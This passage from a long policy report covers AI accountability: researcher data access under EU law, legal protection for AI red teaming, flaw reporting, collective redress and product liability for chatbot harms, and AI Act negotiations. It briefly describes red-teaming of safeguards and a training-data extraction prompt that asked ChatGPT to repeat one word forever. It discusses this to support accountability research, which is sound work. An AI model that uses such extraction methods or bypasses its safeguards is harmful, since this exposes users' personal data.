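Meta's tool covers only posts from accounts with enough followers, and this rule alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts shown to the study's accounts. Within weeks, between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they broke TikTok's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. For each remaining post, TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a browser. The missing information included labels showing that a post was AI-generated or that TikTok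 had reduced the post's reach.

A study of harmful political content that relied only on the official tools would therefore miss many of the relevant posts. Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps only because they had collected posts independently. Scraping is a useful check on official data, but X has promised only to stop forbidding it by contract and could still block it technically.

The auditor of X's plan could repeat this comparison to see whether researchers receive what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor will check only that an application form and a fee waiver exist. They point out that X changed auditors after receiving a critical report from one of the Act's yearly audits.

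### How far the right reaches AI

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The Commission classified it as a very large search engine because it can search the web, a function used by about 159 million people in the EU. OpenAI's new duties, including those under Article 40, apply from January 2027, so researchers could not use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI in 2026.

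Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* explains that AI built into a service the Commission has already designated can also fall under the Act. Examples include Grok in X and AI Overviews in Google Search.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a system related to the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. If the Commission disagrees, a researcher might be able to obtain data on how ChatGPT selects news sources but not on how it responds to a suicidal teenager whose messages don't trigger a search.

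The public route may also be less useful for chatbots than for social media, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, while anyone can see a post on X. Researchers might get little more than they could by questioning ChatGPT themselves.

Vetted researchers could ask for more, such as the number of searches about children's fever medicine, the sources ChatGPT cited and the results of any tests OpenAI ran before changing how it chooses sources. Nobody has yet established whether "data" could include a model's weights, and the examples in the delegated act mostly concern users, recommendations, advertising and moderation.

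The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Its Article 92 evaluations serve the Commission, and it gives a university researcher with a different question no right to the developer's data. Developers that only sell their models to other companies, or whose chatbots have too few users for designation, therefore have no duty under either Act to give outside researchers access to data, and neither does the company behind Tansy.

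Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, called the absence of large language models a "regulatory blind spot". ChatGPT's later designation covers the most widely used chatbot, but the general problem remains because the threshold depends on how many people use a service, not on how dangerous its model is.

### An American data-access bill

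The closest American proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2023. Under the bill, university and nonprofit researchers would have submitted proposals to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much basic research. If the foundation approved a project, the platform would have had to provide the data, and the Federal Trade Commission could have punished a refusal.

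The bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits for scraping public data if they followed privacy rules. That protection would have been useful even if the foundation had taken as long to approve projects as the European regulators have.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would have applied to large platforms built around content that users share with each other, so it would not have covered an ordinary chatbot. A version for AI would need to redefine which companies it covers and what data they must provide.

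### Testing without permission

A researcher without a right to data can still open an account and ask a chatbot questions, but serious safety research often breaks the terms of service. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to try to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025, for example, banned users from bypassing its "protective measures". Anthropic's usage policy banned such attempts unless the company had authorised them.

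The usual penalty is a closed account. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce images very similar to frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed his account, and later closed others he opened to continue the work.

Lawsuits against researchers are rarer but more frightening. In 2023, X sued the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. The nonprofit still had to pay lawyers. A doctoral student might abandon a project after one threatening letter.

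Researchers face less risk of criminal prosecution than they once did. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that researchers who planned to create false accounts to test websites for discrimination would not commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy concerns security flaws, and it is unclear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice.

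#### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed protection for such work in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. It has two parts, and companies could adopt both voluntarily.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts because of this research. Longpre and colleagues recognised that a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts. They suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, and that people whose accounts were closed should have a transparent way to appeal.

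A researcher's protection depends on who decides whether they acted in good faith, and some companies' policies reserved that decision for the company. If a researcher published an embarrassing finding about a model a week before its developer raised money from investors, the developer could decide that publication was irresponsible and withdraw that protection. Approval by an independent body before the research starts would prevent this, but it would exclude amateurs, who discover many flaws by accident.

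A company's promise also binds only that company. A film studio could still sue a researcher over copied images, and a prosecutor could still bring charges, so only legislation could give researchers complete protection.

#### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for legal protection. American copyright law forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The office considers exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in October 2024 it considered one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

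The office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The office recommended this mainly because the researchers' difficulties, such as closed accounts and query limits, came mostly from the companies' control over their own services. An exemption from the law on digital locks would not oblige a company to reopen an account. The office regarded the research as valuable and suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to address the problem.

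The refusal was less of a defeat than it may seem, because it suggests that copyright law is often not what obstructs researchers. However, it did not remove the actual obstacle.

#### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a problem also needs somewhere to report it. Software companies have long accepted reports of security vulnerabilities, and many pay for them through "bug bounties". In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposed extending this practice to AI. Under the proposal, researchers would use a standard report form, developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone affected.

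Tansy shows why such a centre could help. If a researcher finds that Tansy recommends an adult's dose for a small child, the cause could be the Vienna company's instructions or the American developer's model. If the model is the cause, other health chatbots built on it may make the same mistake, and a report sent only to the Vienna company would not reach the companies that run them.

Informal reporting of flaws to AI companies can work well. In 2023 a group that included Google DeepMind researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal passages from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited about 90 days before publishing. But members of a famous laboratory, unlike an unknown student, could expect OpenAI to take their report seriously.

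#### Company policies

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. In 2025 Anthropic paid selected researchers up to $25,000 for finding a general way around one of its safeguards. In October 2025 Google opened a separate reward programme for AI, which pays up to $30,000 but mainly covers security problems. Google asks people who get a model to produce harmful content to report it through the product's ordinary feedback button.

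Programmes that admit only selected researchers, or reward only reports of certain flaws, help companies find what they are already looking for. Researchers who depend on these programmes have less freedom to choose what they study, and their role is closer to that of an auditor who works unpaid or is paid occasionally.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a broader safe harbour for models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them by legal or technical means for their findings. The evaluators must not endanger the public, misuse users' data or disrupt the service, and they must follow the developer's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. The safe harbour covers only research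 on systemic risks, so a study of one chatbot's advice about fever medicine would probably not qualify.

### Independence and its price

Meta's collaboration with about two dozen academics to study the 2020 US election shows why researchers want their own access. According to Pierri and colleagues, a later independent study found that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms during the research period, so the published results made the platform look better at limiting misinformation than it normally was. The academics were reputable, but they depended on Meta to tell them how its system was working. Platforms have since suggested to Pierri and colleagues that researchers propose hypotheses and let the companies test them, which would recreate that dependence.

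The best-known example used to argue against access is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. An academic at Cambridge University created a Facebook personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. It also collected information about their friends, up to 87 million people in all, and the academic passed data to a political consultancy. Conversations with a chatbot can be much more intimate than a Facebook profile, so the potential harm is greater.

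Article 40 deals with this danger fairly well, because a regulator examines each project and can keep the data in a secure environment. However, the process is slow and has delayed the first applicants. Stricter vetting makes misuse less likely but also favours large universities with lawyers. Pierri and colleagues describe a further problem for small teams, which often need data to win a grant but need a grant to pay for the long application.

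If only the research team may see secure data, other scientists cannot check the results by repeating the analysis, and a journal may be reluctant to publish them. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

Companies' claims about secrecy deserve some scepticism. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X argued that confidentiality limited what it could give researchers, but sold similar access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. Confidentiality is a more serious concern for AI models' weights or the details of their safeguards, which companies do not sell.

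If outside testing is protected, criminals could claim to be researchers, and a published method of defeating a safeguard can help them. These risks are a good reason to delay publication briefly and to deny protection to anyone who uses their findings to cause harm. They are a weaker reason to ban the tests themselves, because criminals already ignore the terms of service and a ban mainly stops people who follow rules.

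### From a finding to a sanction

A researcher's finding can take years to lead to a penalty. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. X's deadline for carrying out its remedies is January 2027, so the case will have taken more than three years just to secure better access to public data. A researcher who then used that data to find a new breach would have to wait for a second investigation.

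Publishing findings sometimes brings change faster. AlgorithmWatch found in September 2025 that Google's AI Overviews still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he had left office. It joined a complaint to the German regulator, and soon afterwards its tests produced fewer AI Overviews on political topics, though AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that it does not know why.

Better evidence comes from facial analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. The products were wrong about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, the three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30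 percentage points lower. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, were wrong about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

The comparison strongly suggests that public criticism made the three companies improve, although five companies are too few to prove it. The researchers used the products as any customer could, and no authority imposed a fine. But the companies could also improve quickly because the fault was easy to measure and correcting it did not threaten their business. Amazon publicly disputed the second study's methods, and the researchers had no power to make it respond differently.

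## Collective redress for harm caused by AI

Bad publicity can make a company correct its product, as it probably did with facial analysis software, but it doesn't compensate people the product has already harmed. Those people can complain to an authority, sue alone, or benefit from collective redress, in which one court case combines many people's claims.

The easiest way to respond to harm caused by AI is to complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organisation to do this if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, even if they have not been harmed themselves. The authority must take complaints into account and may fine the company, but the Act gives it no power to award damages. A successful individual lawsuit compensates only the person who brought it. Collective redress can compensate everyone affected and stop the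 practice, but someone must be willing and legally entitled to represent them.

### A million losses of €30

Suppose an AI shopping assistant adds a useless warranty to the orders of a million users. Each user loses €30, so the company gains €30 million, but a lawsuit by one user costs €500.

If each side pays its own costs, a user who sues and wins is still €470 worse off. In most of Europe the loser pays both sides' costs, which helps less than it seems because a user who loses must also pay the company's costs. If the company also spends €500, a user with a 90% chance of winning €30 has a 10% chance of losing €1,000, an average loss of €73. Suing makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 97%. Legal scholars call the decision not to sue in such cases "rational apathy", a term that a post on the blog Transformative Private Law applies to data protection claims.

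A joint action costs €2 million, or €2 per user. Even if the users pay that themselves, each keeps €28 after a win. The action is worth bringing if the chance of winning is above about 7%.

Joint actions also give the company a financial reason to correct the fault. Suppose the correction would have cost €5 million. If a hundred determined users sue individually and win, the company pays them €3,000 plus about €100,000 in legal costs, which is far less than the cost of the correction. If there is a 40% chance that somebody will bring a joint action and win, the company's expected compensation bill is €12 million, so correcting the fault is cheaper.

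All this assumes that the action includes all the users, as it does under an opt-out system, apart from those who ask to leave. Under an opt-in system users have to sign up, and many won't bother for €30. If 5% join, the action can win at most €1.5 million, which is less than it costs, and the company doesn't have to pay the other 95%.

### The Representative Actions Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to have at least one procedure for collective redress on behalf of consumers. The procedure is open only to qualified entities, which are consumer organisations or public bodies designated by a member state. To sue in other member states, an organisation must be a nonprofit with at least 12 months of public work in consumer protection. It must also publish its sources of funding and have procedures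 to stop businesses and funders from influencing it. Member states may set their own criteria for domestic actions and may designate an organisation for a single case.

A qualified entity can ask for an injunction, an order to stop a practice, without consumers having to sign up. It does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A consumer organisation that found the warranty fault in its own tests could therefore go to court before any user complained, although some countries may first require it to give the company two weeks to stop.

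The entity can also ask for redress, which includes compensation, repair, replacement, a lower price, a refund or an end to the contract. It doesn't have to wait for a regulator to establish a breach. Each member state decides whether its own residents must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in. If the shopping assistant's users lived all over Europe, an action in an opt-out country would automatically include only the users living there. A consumer who takes part cannot sue the same company again over the same matter.

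Investors may pay for an action in return for a share of the compensation if national law allows it. The directive bars funded actions against the investor's competitors or against companies on which the investor depends. Courts can examine where the money comes from, order changes to the funding, and refuse to let the entity bring the case if a conflict of interest remains.

According to BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), Spain was the only member state that had not fully adopted the directive by September 2026. Its parliament had postponed the deadline for amendments 53 times, and BEUC thinks political disagreement over opt-out actions and funders is a likely reason.

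### Breaches of the AI Act

The directive covers only breaches of the EU laws on its list. The European Commission's *Article 110* adds the AI Act to that list as item 68. Since August 2026, a qualified entity has therefore been able to sue a company whose breach of the Act harms or may harm consumers.

A consumer organisation can enforce only a few duties so far. It could ask a court to stop a banned practice, such as AI that manipulates people into decisions that cause them significant harm, or to make a chatbot disclose that it is a machine. It cannot rely on the requirements for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

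Compensation is harder to get than an injunction. The directive provides a procedure for claiming compensation, but the right to it has to come from another law. The AI Act has no rule on damages, and the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a directive on AI liability. Claimants therefore have to rely on contract, consumer, data protection or product liability law. If users had not been told that Tansy was a machine, for example, an injunction would be fairly easy to justify, but most users would struggle to show what loss they had suffered as a result.

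Lawyers who defend companies nevertheless expect more such cases. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) points out that one faulty model affects very many people in the same way, and that its logs can preserve evidence of what happened. The firm also expects claimants to sue after the AI Office or a national authority has found a breach, because the regulator will already have done much of the investigation.

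### Defective software

For physical injuries, the most useful new law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product. It also allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people, so a consumer organisation can combine their cases.

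The rules on evidence matter most for AI. Suppose a version of Tansy released in 2027 recommends an adult's dose of fever medicine for a small child, who suffers liver damage. The parents' screenshot and the hospital's records make their claim plausible, so the court must order the Vienna company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and its tests of the doses Tansy recommends for children, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read them.

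The court must presume that Tansy was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- Tansy broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury.
- Tansy obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once the defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that the parents still face excessive difficulty proving their case, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

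In the second situation, audits and official investigations could also help injured families obtain the presumption, if a notified body or authority finds that a medical version of Tansy breaks the AI Act's safety requirements. A failed audit could therefore cost the company far more than the repairs, which might make it less willing to show an auditor its problems.

The parents could also sue the American developer if its model caused the defect, because the model is a component of Tansy. Neither company could exclude this liability in its terms of use. Either could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence may be important for models that behave in ways their developers did not foresee.

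Tansy's maker might also argue that the fault lay in the advice, not in the software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The comparison with a chatbot is weak because the software's purpose is to produce answers, but no court has settled the point under the new directive.

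The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the million users who each lost €30 could not claim compensation under it.

### Results against technology companies in Europe

The Netherlands offers the best evidence on how collective actions work in practice. Its mass claims law, WAMCA, has allowed opt-out actions for damages since 2020. In July 2024 Dutch courts had 80 mass claims pending, 14 of them about data protection, according to CMS's *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case*. BEUC cites a later count of 16 data protection actions up to July 2026, with claims totalling more than €80 billion.

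DutchNews.nl's *Five years on, Dutch mass claim law has yet to deliver a euro* (2025) reported that nobody had received any compensation in the first five years of the Dutch mass claim law, the WAMCA. An evaluation by several Dutch universities found that two cases had ended in settlements but none had reached the distribution of damages, according to Loyens & Loeff's *5 Years Of Dutch Class Actions Under The WAMCA* (2025). Businesses had feared a flood of claims, but claimants filed fewer actions than under the previous law.

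Much of the delay comes from deciding who may sue. Dutch courts took an average of 554 days to decide this at first instance, according to BEUC. Eleven of the 22 member states it lists have a separate stage for such questions. A Slovenian court dismissed a consumer organisation's claim against a bank at this stage almost four years after the organisation filed it.

The Privacy Collective's case against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce shows how long it can take to settle whether a foundation may sue on other people's behalf. The foundation accuses the companies of collecting the data of ten million Dutch internet users without permission and claims €10 billion. A district court held that the foundation did not represent enough of these people, but an appeal court disagreed, partly because the foundation's website had received many "likes". In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court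 ruled that the appeal court had set too low a standard and had not checked whether the likes came from the people concerned, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026). Another appeal court must now decide whether the foundation may sue.

The Dutch opt-out procedure could be unlawful for compensation claims under EU data protection law. That law lets an organisation claim compensation for people who have authorised it to do so, but lawyers disagree about whether the organisation can also claim for people who have not. The *Applied Country Report The Netherlands* (2024) concludes that Dutch law allows this and notes that an Amsterdam court accepted this view in a case against TikTok in 2023. The law firm Houthoff expects the answer to depend on a case involving Amazon pending before the EU's Court of Justice.

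BEUC describes several newer actions. A Dutch foundation is suing Snapchat over addictive design and its use of data, and wants up to €1,000 for each affected consumer. A French consumer organisation is suing Netflix over price increases. In July 2026 a Bavarian court dismissed a consumer organisation's action over advertising on Amazon Prime Video, which affected about 17 million customers, and the organisation appealed. BEUC does not mention the AI Act in connection with any of these actions.

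Orders against unfair practices have a better record. In June 2026 an Austrian consumer organisation announced that the country's Supreme Court had declared 14 of 15 Ryanair fee clauses unlawful. Passengers still have to claim their money back individually, but they can now use a template letter and no longer have to prove that the fees were illegal.

### People grouped by an algorithm

*Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* (Nikiforov, 2025) describes a harder case, in which people are harmed as members of a group that exists only because an algorithm inferred it. A model might label people "likely defaulters" or "high-risk applicants" based on their behaviour. These people do not know each other, and nobody tells them they are in the group.

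Suppose a city's welfare office uses a model to predict fraud. The model singles out people who have recently moved house and often change their phone number, and the office delays payments to 8,000 of them by six weeks. They cannot use the Representative Actions Directive, because they are not acting as consumers and the office is not a trader. Writing on Transformative Private Law, Nikiforov gives workers scored by an employer and students ranked by admissions software as other examples. The Product Liability Directive does not cover late payments either. Data protection law may apply, but on Nikiforov's reading an organisation can claim compensation only for people who have authorised it, and people who don't know they were grouped can't authorise anyone.

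These legal gaps are real, but the group is often easier to identify than Nikiforov suggests. When the office delays payments based on the model's prediction, it has a record of whose payments it delayed, and a court could order it to produce the list. The group is much harder to identify when the harm is a missed opportunity. If a model filters certain people out of the audience for a job advertisement, there may be no record of who would otherwise have seen it.

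People affected by an AI system can benefit from an injunction without knowing about it. In 2020 civil society organisations persuaded a court in The Hague to stop the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a system that combined personal data to predict welfare fraud. They relied on national law, which did not limit such cases to consumers. The judgment protected everyone the system might have flagged but did not compensate anyone.

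Nikiforov proposes opt-out actions, a right to sue for groups other than consumers, and separate categories of damages for people with different degrees of harm. Nikiforov also proposes accepting online expressions of support as proof that an organisation represents the group. This looks less promising since the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling, and people who do not know that they are in a group cannot express support for it.

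It might be better to let public bodies bring the case. Capellà i Ricart (2025), in *Fundamental Rights' Protection in the Digital Environment*, argues that public bodies can demand information from companies and bring together victims who would not otherwise find each other. France already lets public prosecutors bring group actions to stop a breach. EU law requires member states to give equality bodies, which combat discrimination, some role in court, but does not guarantee that they can sue without an identified victim. Public bodies may also be more reluctant than private claimants to sue the government that funds them.

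### American class actions

In an American class action, one or more injured people sue through a law firm, without needing an approved consumer organisation to act for them. A judge decides whether they may represent everyone in the same position. When they seek damages, the questions that all members share must generally outweigh those that differ from person to person. Members are normally included unless they opt out. Each side usually pays its own lawyers, and the claimants' firm takes a share of any money it wins, so ordinary members risk very little.

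Claimants also need a law under which they can sue. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets private persons sue for a breach. California's law on companion chatbots contains one and sets damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so an injured user can recover that amount without proving a loss that large. Where a statute has no such right, as with the Illinois law on frontier models, claimants must use general laws on negligence, defective products, discrimination or consumer protection.

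Class actions over AI have already produced large settlements. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The claims were unusually easy to combine because a list could show which books Anthropic had copied. Many AI companies try to avoid class actions through terms of use that require each customer to go to private arbitration, but courts do not always enforce these terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a federal judge refused to enforce such a clause in a case over subscriptions to xAI's Grok because the sign-up page did not display the terms clearly enough.

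#### The Workday case

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Federal age discrimination law requires people to opt in to a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so since the court provisionally approved one in May 2025. The applicants also want the court to approve opt-out classes, which Workday says would include millions of people. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

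On 10 November Workday asked the court to reject the classes and dissolve the age group. It argues that employers decide whom to reject, that they configure its software in different ways, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also points out that the data the applicants obtained does not include age. Bot Mutiny stresses that the court has not yet accepted any of these arguments. The court will hear them on 9 March 2027.

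The applicants cannot tell from a rejection letter whether software ranked their applications. Workday and the employers have much better access to that information. A periodic audit that recorded scores by age could have supplied the missing evidence, but even New York City's compulsory bias audits cover only race and sex.

#### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In most American lawsuits over injuries and deaths linked to chatbots, each family brings its own case rather than joining a class action, and a court handles the preparation of the cases together. California has combined many of the cases against OpenAI in this way. The court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a suit by the Raine family, whose 16-year-old son died in 2025. The cases concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact, according to *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California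 JCCP* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families.

In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants suing OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families share the cost of lawyers and experts but keep separate claims, so a court can consider what ChatGPT told each person and what else was happening in that person's life.

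One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would mean that strict product liability does not apply and the families must prove negligence. The families object to design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate. In a similar case in 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas in its messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could consider the question.

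*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes three kinds of lawsuit that OpenAI faced within two days in October 2026. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the company's collection of children's data. Four new individual claimants sued over personal harm, and their lawyers expect these cases to join those already coordinated. Eight state attorneys general sued mainly over OpenAI's allegedly false promises of safety. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

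Claims against social media companies over harm to young people are further along than claims over AI and may indicate what to expect. In March 2026 claimants won verdicts in state courts in New Mexico and California, and thousands of other claims were pending in a federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). A few early trials often lead to a general settlement because both sides learn how juries value the claims. But the results may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot writes its own messages, while social media mostly displays what other people have written.

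### Compensation, deterrence and independence

The main benefit of collective redress is that people with small losses can be paid at all. Critics reply that class members often receive little and that many never claim their share. The European results so far support the critics. The Anthropic settlement suggests that the outcome depends heavily on records, because a court can distribute the money without asking each victim for proof if a company's files show who lost what.

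Supporters also expect lawsuits to make companies more careful, though critics worry that companies will become too cautious. *Collective Action in the Netherlands*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, warns that they might spend money on legal risks instead of research. It estimates that 31 Dutch companies could lose up to €5.5 billion in market value if mass litigation grew quickly. The estimate relies on American experience, and the number of Dutch actions has fallen since the new law, so such growth looks unlikely for now. Slow courts also reduce the danger to companies, but they weaken deterrence, because damages that might be due in ten years have little effect on a company's decision to launch a product.

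A third advantage is that private claimants can act when an agency lacks the staff or political support. Private claimants sued first over ChatGPT, with the Raine family filing in 2025 and the nine states mentioned above in 2026. Sceptics point out that many collective actions only follow an agency's findings, and that may be true of future cases under the AI Act.

### Weak claims, funders and proof

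A collective action can be so expensive to defend that a company settles a claim it would probably win. Suppose a company faces a €30 million claim with a 5% chance of success, and its defence would cost €1 million. If each side pays its own costs, the company saves money by settling for anything below €2.5 million. If the loser pays both sides' costs, as under the European rule, and the claimants' costs are €2 million, the figure falls to €1.65 million, and the claimants risk €3 million by suing. The European rule therefore discourages weak claims, as does the courts' power to dismiss obviously unfounded ones early. But the rule can also deter a small consumer organisation from bringing a good claim, which is one reason these organisations seek funding from investors.

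Those investors take a share of the compensation. A funder that pays for the €30 million action in return for 30% receives €9 million if the case succeeds, and each user gets €21 instead of €30. Users still get more than they would without a case, and the funder loses its money if the case fails. With a 30% chance of winning, the funder can expect to receive €2.7 million for the €2 million it spends. Control is a more serious problem than price, since a funder may prefer a quick payment to a safer product. According to Houthoff, an Amsterdam court hearing a case against X learned that the foundation bringing the claim used the same funding for its other actions, and asked how much control the foundation kept over the case. The universities that evaluated the Dutch law also found that only cases with high potential returns are likely to attract funders, so a case about serious harm to a few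 thousand people may attract none.

Companies complain that they cannot predict their liability because courts have not decided whether chatbots are products or whether opt-out claims are valid under data protection law. Claimants face the same uncertainty and are usually less able to afford a long wait for a ruling. Early judgments should reduce the uncertainty for both sides, but settlements, which are quicker, do not clarify the law.

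Causation is the hardest problem for many AI claims. The shopping assistant's victims can prove their loss with a receipt, but a rejected job applicant might have been rejected without the software too, and a suicide usually has several causes. Courts can partly deal with this by first deciding common questions, such as whether the product was defective and what the company knew, and leaving each person's injury for later. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted a similar approach in July 2026 in a case about manipulated interest rates. The new Product Liability Directive will also help some injured people by presuming causation where a defect typically leads to their kind of injury. That presumption should work for Tansy's victims, because doctors know what an overdose of fever medicine does to a child's liver. It may be less useful for teenagers harmed by months of conversation with a chatbot,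 since doctors know much less about those effects.

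## How the three instruments fared in European negotiations

European lawmakers adopted some form of audits, researcher access and collective redress, but each is narrower than its supporters wanted. Only a few AI systems need an independent audit before sale. Researchers obtained their right to data through the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. Consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the AI Act, but the EU abandoned a proposal that would have made it easier to win damages for harm caused by AI.

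EU laws begin with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide what they want to change and then negotiate a common text.

### Why the Commission preferred self-assessment

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission received 1,215 contributions to a 2020 public consultation, 352 of them from companies and business associations. Of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement, more than half wanted companies to assess high-risk systems themselves before sale and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards. Business associations particularly favoured this approach. Respondents to such consultations are not a representative sample.

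The European Commission took this approach in April 2021. It argued that professional certifiers had much more experience with product safety than with the risks of other AI systems, such as discrimination in hiring. It also said that AI was changing quickly, expertise in auditing it was only starting to develop, and notified bodies would need time to expand. Strong enforcement after sale, it argued, would make up for the lack of an outside check beforehand. This depended on well-staffed authorities, and the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff. Germany later estimated that a single agency would need 33.2 posts.

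The Commission presented self-assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase", so its proposal let it require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas of Annex III, such as employment and credit, without a new law. Before using this power, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist. Parliament and the Council can object. The power is still in the Act, but the Commission has not used it.

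The exception in 2021 was remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In explaining its proposal, the Commission described outside assessment as the rule for these systems, but the proposed article let makers avoid it by applying official standards.

### Calls for outside assessment

In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for high-risk AI to be assessed by an outside body before sale as a general rule. So did Germany's TÜV Association, whose members earn money from such assessments. Their main argument was that a company should not be the only judge of a system that can deprive people of a job or a loan. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) took a more moderate position, arguing for stronger safeguards around self-assessment and criteria clear enough for someone to verify.

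Parliament did not adopt the general rule either. It approved its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, left self-assessment in place for seven of the eight areas. One amendment, which the final Act omits, required a notified body for a biometric system if its maker thought it needed one. This would have changed little, since makers could already hire an assessor and careless ones would not have volunteered.

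Parliament had more success with smaller changes. It expanded the biometric category to include software that infers emotions or other personal characteristics, so more makers may need an assessment by a notified body. It also wanted certificates to expire after four years instead of five, but the final Act applies the four-year limit only to the uses in Annex III. The Act also lowers assessment fees for small companies.

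The Commission proposed that in exceptional cases, such as a threat to people's lives, a market surveillance authority could allow a system into use before its conformity assessment was complete. Parliament's amendment would also have required a judge's approval, but the final Act leaves the decision to the authority.

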